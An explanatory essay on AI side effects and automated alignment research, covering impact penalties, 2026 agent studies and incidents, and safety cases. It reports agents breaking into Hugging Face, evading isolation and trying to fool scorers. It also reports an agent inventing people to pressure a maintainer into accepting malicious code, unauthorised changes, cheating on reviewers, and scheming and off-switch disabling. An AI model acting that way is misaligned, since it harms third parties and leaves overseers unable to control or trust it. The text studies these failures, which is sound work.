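An ethics committee's job is to protect the patients and animals in an experiment, but research can also have harmful side effects elsewhere. The cancer project could use up tumour samples that other teams need, occupy a shared computing cluster for a month, or enrol so many patients with a rare cancer that no other trial can find any.

The obvious instruction, to develop the drug and disturb nothing important, requires the AI to judge which changes are important. As with the two hormones earlier, it can't make that judgment from the facts alone. Researchers disagree about whether a system can follow such an instruction without a full account of what matters to people.

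### Penalising every change

One way to avoid the value question is to drop the word "important" and discourage all large changes. "Any large change" may be much easier to define than "any bad change", and an agent that avoids all large changes will avoid the large bad ones. It will also avoid some harmless changes, but that might be acceptable. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), the DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna called this "minimalistic value alignment". Even if an agent doesn't do exactly what people want, it might at least avoid catastrophes.

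Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give two examples. An agent that has to cross a room can walk around a vase, so it shouldn't break it. An agent that has to make an omelette must break some eggs. A ban on irreversible changes would protect the vase but forbid the omelette, so they subtract a penalty from the agent's reward instead:

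total reward = reward for the task − β × deviation from the baseline.

The baseline is a state of the world to compare the present one with, and β is the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the second that the agent saves by walking into the vase, but not the value of the omelette.

The simplest measure of deviation is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. By that measure, breaking a hundred vases is no worse than breaking one, because either makes the baseline unreachable. Krakovna and colleagues' own measure, relative reachability, averages the loss over all possible states of the world:

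deviation = (1/N) × Σ max(R₀(s) − R₁(s), 0), summed over all N states s.

R₀(s) is how easily the agent could reach state s from the baseline, and R₁(s) is how easily it can reach s now. Either value is 0 if the agent can never reach s from that starting point. Each broken vase puts more states out of reach, so the penalty is larger for a hundred broken vases than for one.

The choice of baseline also matters. If the baseline is the world as the agent first found it, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In a simulated restaurant, such an agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to keep a customer from eating it. If the baseline is the world as it would now be had the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to undo its own good work. One agent earned its reward by rescuing a vase from a belt that would have taken it to be destroyed, then put the vase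 back. A medical agent with this baseline might have a reason to let a cured patient die, since the patient would have died without it.

Krakovna and colleagues preferred to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything the agent had already done. They also projected both possibilities into the future so that delayed effects would count.

### Keeping other goals within reach

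Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, generalised this idea from states to goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, which the agent is not supposed to pursue. The agent then loses reward whenever an action changes how well it could achieve them. For an action a,

penalty(a) = Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|, summed over the auxiliary goals.

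Qᵢ(a) is how well the agent could achieve auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then did its best to achieve that goal. Qᵢ(nothing) is the same quantity if it does nothing now. The reward for the action becomes

score(a) = R(a) − λ × penalty(a) / Σ Qᵢ(nothing),

where R(a) is the reward for the main task and λ is the weight of the penalty. The division makes the result independent of the units in which the designer measures the auxiliary goals.

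Suppose the cancer system needs tumour tissue from a shared freezer. It can use all the tissue and finish its test this week, for a reward of 1. Or it can take a small piece and grow more cells, which takes a month and earns 0.85. The designer has chosen three auxiliary goals.

| How well the system could still achieve each goal | Do nothing | Use all the tissue | Grow more cells |
|---|---|---|---|
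| Study another cancer with the tissue | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Run a large calculation on the shared cluster | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Retrace last year's results in the shared database | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Penalty | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Score at λ = 0.25 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.825 |
| Score at λ = 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The values for doing nothing add up to 20, so using all the tissue scores 1 − λ × 8/20 and growing more cells scores 0.85 − λ × 2/20. Growing more cells, the careful method, scores higher when λ is above 0.5, even if the system hasn't learned that other teams might want the tissue.

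Even arbitrary auxiliary goals may protect what people care about, because the same resources serve many purposes. A robot that breaks expensive factory equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one its designer should have given it. Turner and colleagues tested this with random auxiliary goals and found that as few as five goals were enough to prevent side effects. The main version of their agent passed all five of their tests, one of which required it not to disable its own off-switch. An agent using an early form of relative reachability passed three. But the tests only involved agents moving around grids of a few squares.

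### Where values come back in

The formula doesn't mention human values, but the designer has to choose the weight, the auxiliary goals and the baseline, and all three choices can depend on values.

In the freezer example, the system uses up the tissue if λ is below 0.5, grows more cells if λ is between 0.5 and 8.5, and does nothing if λ is above 8.5. Turner and colleagues suggest, loosely, that λ expresses how wrong the designer thinks the stated reward may be. How wrong it may be is partly a factual matter, but how cautious to be also depends on how bad a mistake would be.

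Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of the penalty weight β in each environment and kept the one that performed best by the designer's true preferences, which the agent could not see. This is reasonable in a toy restaurant, where everybody knows the customer should get the sushi. In superhuman research, the designer would need to know which outcomes were good before choosing the weight, and the penalty was supposed to make that unnecessary.

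The choice of auxiliary goals matters just as much. If the designer leaves out the first goal in the table, using all the tissue carries no penalty and growing more cells carries a small one. The system then empties the freezer at any value of λ.

Even a long list of goals can leave out other people's losses, because Turner and colleagues' penalty measures only what the agent itself could achieve. Suppose the cancer system enrols every patient with a rare cancer. Its own abilities hardly change, because it can still study those patients, but a rival team's trial has to close. *Be Considerate* (2021) proposes also counting what other agents could achieve. That would protect the rival team if the designer included it, so someone has to decide whose losses count.

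The baseline causes trouble when doing nothing is harmful. Suppose the freezer has just broken down, and the tissue will spoil unless the system acts at once. Doing nothing would reduce the first goal's value to 2, while moving the tissue to a working freezer would keep it at 10. The system would therefore incur a penalty of 8 for saving the tissue, the same as for using it up when the freezer was working. Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses for a good reason. An agent that disables its off-switch can achieve more than one that lets people turn it off, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage disabling the switch. But their rule can't distinguish rescuing tissue from resisting shutdown, a distinction people can make because they know why they object only to the second.

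It is also often unclear what doing nothing means. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. If it did nothing it would crash, so it gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car when the result is compared with a crash. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but they found it hard to define a baseline that would suit every task. The same problem arises in a laboratory, where it is unclear whether doing nothing in the middle of an animal study includes no longer feeding the rats.

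### What became of impact penalties

Critics doubted that the method would work outside a grid. In an online discussion, *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, one contributor pointed out that nobody cares about most changes in the real world, such as the movement of air molecules. Random auxiliary goals would mostly concern changes like these. The designer could keep the agent from seeing individual molecules, but then the agent might also miss a poisonous gas.

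Small actions can also have huge effects that are hard to predict. Taking a different route to work may change which people are eventually born, so strictly speaking no action has a low impact. People hold each other responsible only for effects they could easily have foreseen. An agent that was similarly excused for other effects might deliberately use them to cause harm.

The discussion also quotes the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who thinks it is hard for an impact penalty to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the system do useful work. A cure for cancer, for example, is supposed to have an enormous impact, since the patients it saves will go back to work, have children and draw pensions. Exempting all the cure's consequences from the penalty would also exempt the bad ones.

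By 2021, Krakovna agreed that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of values. On AXRP she mentioned an example from Stuart Armstrong, in which an agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Perhaps nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but somebody may mind a great deal if it is special in some way. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) likewise argued that designers still need to specify which impacts are good and bad, and that how to do so was an open problem.

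Defenders of impact penalties can accept this, because the method is still worthwhile if it needs much less information about human values than a complete account would. *Low impact agency* (2023) argues that people agree more about what counts as a large impact than about what is good. Where they disagree, a system could treat an act as high-impact if anyone would. But a new cancer drug has a large impact on any company that sells the old one, so the system couldn't develop the drug unless someone decided to exclude the company's losses.

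*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) changed the question by observing that describing a motive, such as limiting one's impact, is different from knowing how to train an AI system to have it. It argued that most of the work towards low-impact superintelligent AI begins with understanding how AI systems generalise from their training. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) still uses the formula, but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers and adjusts the weight to keep bad outcomes below a rate the user has chosen.

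Unlike the grid agents, today's language models are trained on human text, which surely gives them enough information to predict that another team would mind losing its samples. This supports the only-new-knowledge view for familiar side effects, provided that the models use that information when they act.

### Asking the operator

A system could also apply the separation view to side effects by keeping them as small as possible and asking the operator about any that remain. This works well in the freezer example. The system reports that it needs all of the lung samples, and the operator calls the other team. Neither the operator nor the other team has to understand the chemistry, and nobody has to define "important" in advance.

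Asking the operator becomes less useful when the operator can't understand the effects. Suppose the system designs bacteria to manufacture the drug and reports that their waste will alter the balance of two hundred microbial species in the soil near the factory. The operator could refuse everything unfamiliar, which would stop most superhuman work, or approve everything, which would make asking pointless.

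The system could instead describe the effect in terms that matter to the operator, for example by saying that nearby farmers may need more fertiliser in ten years. The operator can judge that. But two hundred changes in the soil have countless consequences, so the system has to choose which to work out and which to mention, and the operator has no way to notice what it leaves out. To choose well, the system needs to know what people care about, but asking the operator was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

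Operators can also be mistaken, and current agents don't handle this well. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested agents on 365 tasks in which someone falsely told them that correct work was wrong. The agents damaged the work in up to 60 per cent of runs. Weaker models tended to admit to the supposed mistake and then make the change, while stronger ones often damaged the work even after finding evidence that it was correct. They should have left the work alone and asked for the missing evidence. A person who doesn't understand a superhuman design is more likely to say wrongly that it contains a mistake, so asking the operator could itself cause side effects if the agent defers too readily.

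### What agents did in 2026

An agent also has to notice that it needs permission, and then wait for it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 office tasks and found that they made changes the user had not authorised in 15.2 per cent of all runs. They also did so in 12.8 per cent of the runs in which they completed the task, and a user who checked only for completion would have missed those changes. Unauthorised changes were most common when the instructions were ambiguous, but the rate still averaged 8.4 per cent on tasks that had traps and no ambiguity.

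Two incidents in July 2026 were far more serious. In the first, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability when some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had worked out a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

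Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, and they began looking for ways to fool the program that scored their work. According to METR, they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this program worked. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. At least one agent concluded that the activity was malicious and took no part, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of METR's report.

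METR's account has limits. METR had so much material that it left much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, and its data lacked a small part of the activity. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. METR did not see OpenAI's own August report before publication and did not check its claims.

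The second incident happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models were given a hacking challenge on simulated networks. The institute deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

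In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused to approve the code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

If each run involved a single model, then 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about 21 per cent, included an unsanctioned action. This rate may not apply elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents used accounts it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. In several runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. But some agents went beyond their scope even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

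### Familiar boundaries

In both incidents, the agents did things that people have long recognised as wrong, such as breaking into another company's computers or deceiving a volunteer. The incidents therefore don't support the new-questions view. They bear on the last premise of the only-new-knowledge view, that a system acts on the values it has learned. In the Hugging Face case, hundreds of agents went ahead with something that many of them could tell was out of bounds.

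One objection is that the agents may have thought none of it was real. Their whole task was a hacking exercise, and AISI can't yet say when its agents understood they were acting on the real world. If they believed the volunteer was part of the exercise, they made a mistake of fact and may not have been indifferent to him. But someone who cares about strangers would be careful if there were a serious chance that they were real. This excuse is also weaker for the Hugging Face agents, because going beyond their assigned tasks was wrong even within the exercise.

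Drug development is very different from a hacking test with the filters off, so the test's rates shouldn't be applied to the cancer project. But like the test, the project will include some impossible tasks, since there may be no drug that does what the company wants, and nobody will know in advance which tasks those are. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. The office tasks are closer to the project's daily work, and there the agents made unauthorised changes without anyone asking them to hack anything.

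AISI had not told its agents to stay away from real people, and had relied on their learned values instead. It explains that such instructions had not clearly seemed necessary for models with alignment training. It now says that evaluations should assume a capable model may try to go beyond its remit, and it is tightening controls on internet access and adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen.

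Such rules would also help the cancer project. The company could let the system write only to its own database, take no more than a tenth of any shared stock and contact nobody outside the company. People can write and enforce these limits without understanding the biology, which is a strength of the separation view. But the limits also need technical enforcement, since OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another too.

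Written limits help less with the soil around the factory, because nobody would have thought to write a rule about those two hundred species of microbe. The system would have to realise without being told that the farmers might care, and then hold back or ask. Agents that don't reliably stop at a boundary they have recognised can't be trusted to do that.

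## Alignment research: who judges what is safe enough

When agents cross boundaries they have recognised, their developers will want to fix that fault in the next model. Finding out how is alignment research, which AI companies have begun to assign to AI systems as well.

Suppose the drug company plans to replace its AI system with a far more capable successor, and asks the present system to make the successor safe and check the result. This work helps determine which toxicity limits the successor will set and which side effects it will avoid, even though it consists of training runs, statistics and code and looks as technical as the chemistry. If the present system gives too little weight to nerve damage when it designs a drug, it harms the patients who take that drug. The same mistake in training and testing its successor could harm the patients of every drug the successor develops, which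 makes alignment research the hardest test of the only-new-knowledge view.

### The case for starting with checkable work

In 2022, OpenAI claimed that fairly narrow AI systems with human-level ability in the relevant fields would be enough to automate alignment research. It expected these to be easier to align than general-purpose systems or systems much smarter than people. If that is right, developers don't need to already have a system with excellent judgment about everything in order to build one.

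In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith develops a similar idea, the "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), which he credits to Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI in 2022. An alignment MVP is an AI system that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and probably much easier. People could still supervise its work and step in when they saw a problem.

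He sorts research by how people evaluate it. For some research, they only need to check whether a number went up. For what he calls normal science, they can use experiments or proofs. For conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can do little except think about it, and he considers humanity's record there much weaker. Since much of alignment research is normal science, he would automate that part first. The automated researchers could then do a huge amount of work on ways to evaluate the rest, for example by studying how a model's behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't.

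This plan relies less on a system's learned values, because experiments can expose bad research whatever the researcher's values are. But experiments show only how a model behaves, and people still have to decide whether that behaviour is acceptable. OpenAI also hoped narrow systems could do this work, but so far the best-known automated alignment researchers run on general-purpose models.

### Ten failures and twenty-eight researchers

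An experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) strongly supports the optimistic case. It covered ten widely studied faults that a deployed model might plausibly have, including deception, power seeking, privacy violations and sycophancy (giving in to a user's opinion instead of sticking to the truth). Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train each fault out of a small open model.

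1. Four agents survey the existing research.
2. Five "automated alignment researchers" then work in parallel. Each reads the survey and the others' results, picks a method, and writes a short paper about it before seeing how well it works.
3. An AI monitor reads the code. It rejects methods that copy a stronger model's answers or use material from the tests.
4. The automated researcher trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip.
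5. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks, and disqualifies the method if the model has clearly become worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.
6. The automated researchers read the results and try again, for up to 48 hours.

The score for each benchmark is the share of the gap to perfection that the training closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

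Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 human researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults. They had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then carried out. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

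The design of the comparison favoured the agents, because the people could not revise an idea after seeing its score, and each winning automated method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so its result was partly luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. Anthropic's most striking figures are for deception, where the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the people 20 per cent. But the human figure is an average for six researchers' ideas. Claude's best method did 20 per cent better than the best human idea.

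Chen and colleagues also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the AI reviewer, for example by disguising a banned plan. None of the 39 was a method the study reported as its best.

### What people had already decided

Chen and colleagues made most of the value judgments before the agents started, by choosing and defining the faults and selecting the benchmarks. They recommend a similar division of labour for future work, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. This approach follows the separation view, and it worked well in the study. But because people supplied most of the values, the study is weak evidence that an AI system could supply them itself.

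Chen and colleagues wrote in a web version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The other version refers to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", which is more accurate because fallible humans specified them.

Even the rule for combining the scores contains a value judgment. The jailbreak benchmarks use three ways of tricking a model into answering a harmful request: adding a string of text designed to confuse it, asking it to play a role, and rewording the request. Suppose two training methods close the following shares of the gap:

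| | Added text | Role-play | Rewording | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Method B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.43 |

B does better on the ordinary average, and A does better on the geometric mean (the cube root of the product of the three shares). Chen and colleagues chose the geometric mean to reward methods that improve every benchmark. That choice makes sense if attackers will look for the weakest point, but less sense if few people will ever try the third trick. How much uneven protection matters depends partly on who would get hurt.

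Fixing one fault can also worsen another. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten faults at once in an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours, it found a set of about 2,400 training examples that closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Chen and colleagues rejected any solution that made the model refuse more harmless requests. They were right to do so, because a model that avoids helping poisoners by refusing to discuss toxicology is useless to the cancer project. But somebody still has to decide how many useful answers to give up to prevent one dangerous answer.

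Anthropic admits that the list of faults left some out, such as political bias. Political bias would have been hard to add because people disagree about what an unbiased answer looks like. Other faults may be too rare or too new for anyone to have built a benchmark for them.

### Why applying a principle takes discretion

Chen and colleagues define a privacy violation as "revealing or acting on personal information where it should not", and their definition of power seeking refers to a "gratuitous advantage". Anyone applying these definitions has to decide when a model should keep a secret and which advantages are gratuitous.

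Suppose a woman in the cancer trial learns she carries a dangerous gene, which her sister has a good chance of carrying too. The woman wants nobody to know. The sister asks the company's AI system whether she should get tested. Two conscientious doctors who both believe in privacy could disagree about what the system should say. Anyone building a benchmark would have to pick one answer or leave the case out.

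In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) find the same need for discretion in the research itself. Agents that attack a model to look for faults have to decide which behaviours to look for, how to construct the test situation, how to interpret what the model did and how to present the results, even though the task seems to have clear criteria of success. People may write every principle and still leave much of its meaning to the agents that apply it. This is a problem for the separation view if that view expects people only to state principles at the start.

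On the only-new-knowledge view, the system can exercise this discretion because it has learned how people exercise it. This is plausible for most cases, but in the sisters' case, a system that had learned perfectly how doctors judge would have learned both answers.

### How a safety assessment can go wrong without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues at AISI are more worried about the step at which someone combines all the research into a verdict. They set aside the possibility that an AI system sabotages the work.

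1. People and AI agents study the next system and produce an "overall safety assessment", which estimates the probability that it is not scheming, meaning that it is not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. To justify deployment, the assessment has to show a low risk, and its probabilities have to be reliable.
2. Nobody can measure the alignment of a very advanced system directly, because that would mean giving it a real chance to do serious harm. Researchers therefore use proxies, such as honesty tests, signals inside the network and experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how much these reveal about the system itself.
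3. They also have to combine many pieces of evidence that may be wrong for the same reason.
4. Both are fuzzy tasks, meaning tasks without clear criteria of success. People can easily check some fuzzy tasks, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. These two are much harder to check, because human judgment about them is systematically flawed.
5. Agents that learn from people's approval will therefore make mistakes, and mostly of the kind that people don't notice.
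6. The assessment looks convincing, and the company deploys a dangerous system in good faith.

A calculation shows how much damage the third step can do. Suppose researchers initially think the successor is as likely to be scheming as not, then run ten experiments that all give reassuring results. Suppose also that an honest system would give each of those results 90 per cent of the time and a scheming one 30 per cent. If the experiments are independent, each result triples the odds in favour of honesty. After ten, the odds are 3¹⁰ to 1, so the probability of scheming is about 1 in 59,000.

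Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that there is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is wrong. If it is, a scheming system would pass each test as easily as an honest one. The probability of all ten reassuring results is then

- 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349 for an honest system, and
- 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.035 for a scheming one.

The odds in favour of honesty are only about 10 to 1, so the probability of scheming is about 9 per cent. Each experiment was sound if the theory was right, and nobody lied about the results.

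Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to catch in automated research. Copies of one model share their training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. They produce more work than people can review carefully, and may eventually use arguments that nobody can follow. Some of their mistakes are unlike human ones. For instance, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it was in a test.

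In most sciences, later experiments correct earlier mistakes. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible "aether", but gave it up after experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on this, because the experiment that exposes the mistake may be the deployment of a dangerous system.

OpenAI's experience suggests this is too pessimistic about smaller mistakes. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff who used a new model internally saw failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. Gradual deployment can let people correct a mistake if they notice it and it does little harm. It offers much less protection against a system that behaves well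 until it has the power to do serious damage.

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two remedies, which resemble ideas behind the only-new-knowledge and separation views. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones, or they could split a hard task into parts that people can judge. But some parts would still require difficult judgments, and existing methods for combining the parts don't handle shared errors well.

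### Errors of fact and judgments of value

Most of the errors Bowkis and colleagues describe are factual. For example, researchers can be wrong about whether ten experiments depend on one theory, or whether an honesty test predicts how a model behaves outside the test. A superhuman researcher might make fewer of these errors than people do. Insofar as the errors are factual, alignment research needs only new knowledge to avoid them.

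Bowkis and colleagues say that the next system goes into use if its assessment is "good enough", but they don't give a figure for how low the probability of failure must be. Under the rule for accepting a hypothesis, the acceptable probability depends on how much worse it would be to deploy a scheming system than to hold back an honest one. The table applies that rule to the ten experiments.

| How much worse wrongly deploying is | If the risk is 1 in 59,000 | If the risk is 9 per cent |
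|---|---|---|
| 5 times | Deploy | Deploy |
| 1,000 times | Deploy | Hold back |
| 1,000,000 times | Hold back | Hold back |

Someone in the middle row who believes the mistaken assessment will deploy the system because of a factual error, and will regret it once they learn about the shared theory. People in different rows who accept the same probability still disagree about values. Holding back an honest system could delay a cancer cure, while deploying a scheming one might harm people who never wanted the cure or the system. The limit on acceptable risk also has to allow for later systems, since a 1 per cent risk for each of ten generations adds up to nearly 10 per cent.

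Choosing a proxy for alignment involves both a factual question and a value judgment. How well a test predicts scheming is a factual question, but whether scheming is the right thing to predict depends on which faults matter. Under the definition that Bowkis and colleagues use, an agent can misbehave in isolated ways, such as exploiting a flaw in how it earns its reward, without scheming. A successor that openly gave too little weight to nerve damage would not be scheming either. It could pass a perfectly accurate test for scheming, and the engineers might call it aligned even if the patients disagreed.

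### Whether models judge research as experts do

A system in charge of alignment research would also have to judge which projects are worth pursuing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether current models can do this the way experienced safety researchers do.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. Four researchers worked on each question, first alone and then in pairs, where they discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

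Baig and colleagues then compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair. Before the discussions, they agreed on which of two proposals was better 53 per cent of the time, barely above chance. After the discussions, they agreed 49 per cent of the time overall, but 68 per cent of the time when the researcher felt strongly confident.

To build the benchmark, they kept comparisons in which a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 comparisons. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77 per cent of the preferred answers. A stricter estimate by Baig and colleagues is 83 per cent, but it covers only 50 of the comparisons.

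The models scored between about 41 and 60 per cent. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest and was the only one to beat chance, though narrowly. Some of the models' faults were superficial. Showing the two proposals in the opposite order could shift a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, which the instructions had told them not to focus on. On the 74 comparisons between answers to different questions, Fable 5 scored 69 per cent, so a later model may well match the researchers.

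An AI that matched the researchers on this benchmark would still be untested on the hardest cases. A benchmark needs right answers, so Baig and colleagues looked for comparisons on which people agree, and their filters removed many disputed ones. They had also recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 23 per cent of these disagreements, the researchers had different factual expectations, for example about how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 17 per cent, one of them had misread the proposal. In another 21 per cent, they gave different weight to a project's importance, tractability and novelty, or combined them differently. Better knowledge might resolve the first two kinds of disagreement, but not the third.

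Suppose one project would probably make today's chatbots a little more honest, and another has a small chance of preventing a disaster in ten years. Two researchers could agree on every probability and still choose different projects. A model with a perfect score on TASTE might prefer either one. If that model ran most of the world's alignment research, it would apply its preference thousands of times, and nobody would know whose preference it was. Researchers could study this by giving models the discarded comparisons and checking whether they report that experts disagree, and why, instead of just picking one option.

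### Safety cases and acceptable risk

Other industries typically present this kind of judgment in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Whether a system is acceptably safe is a value judgment.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, which is training by reward on the most advanced models. OpenAI says this documentation should ideally amount to a safety case, but calls this an aspiration because AI systems show new and complex behaviour at each level of capability, which makes it hard to be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.

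The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the proposal's many concrete measures. Developers should test their containment by attacking it, keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and use monitoring that can pause a run automatically. They should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and stop the run if this passes a set threshold. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the model's later use. They specify the right kinds of evidence, but somebody still has to choose the thresholds and decide when the evidence is strong enough.

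OpenAI mostly judges for itself whether its models are safe enough. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, it does not deploy a model with dangerous capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model can move to the next stage. Late that month, OpenAI proposed shared rules under which every developer would have to pass safety checks as its models improved. According to an AI-assisted news summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal did not specify the first threshold or the evidence a developer would need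 to pass it.

A company can sometimes make a good decision about safety without an exact threshold. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI could see that the new model was worse than the old one, so it didn't need to know exactly how much deception would be too much. The comparison would have been less helpful if the new model had been slightly more honest and far more capable, because a small remaining fault could then do more damage.

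Britain's workplace safety regulator publishes its limits on risk, and an AI developer could also publish the highest probability of catastrophe it will accept from a new model. Outsiders could debate that limit without understanding the model. But they would still have to trust the risk estimate that the company compared with the limit, and if the current AI system had written the safety case for its successor, they would also have to trust that system's choice of proxies.
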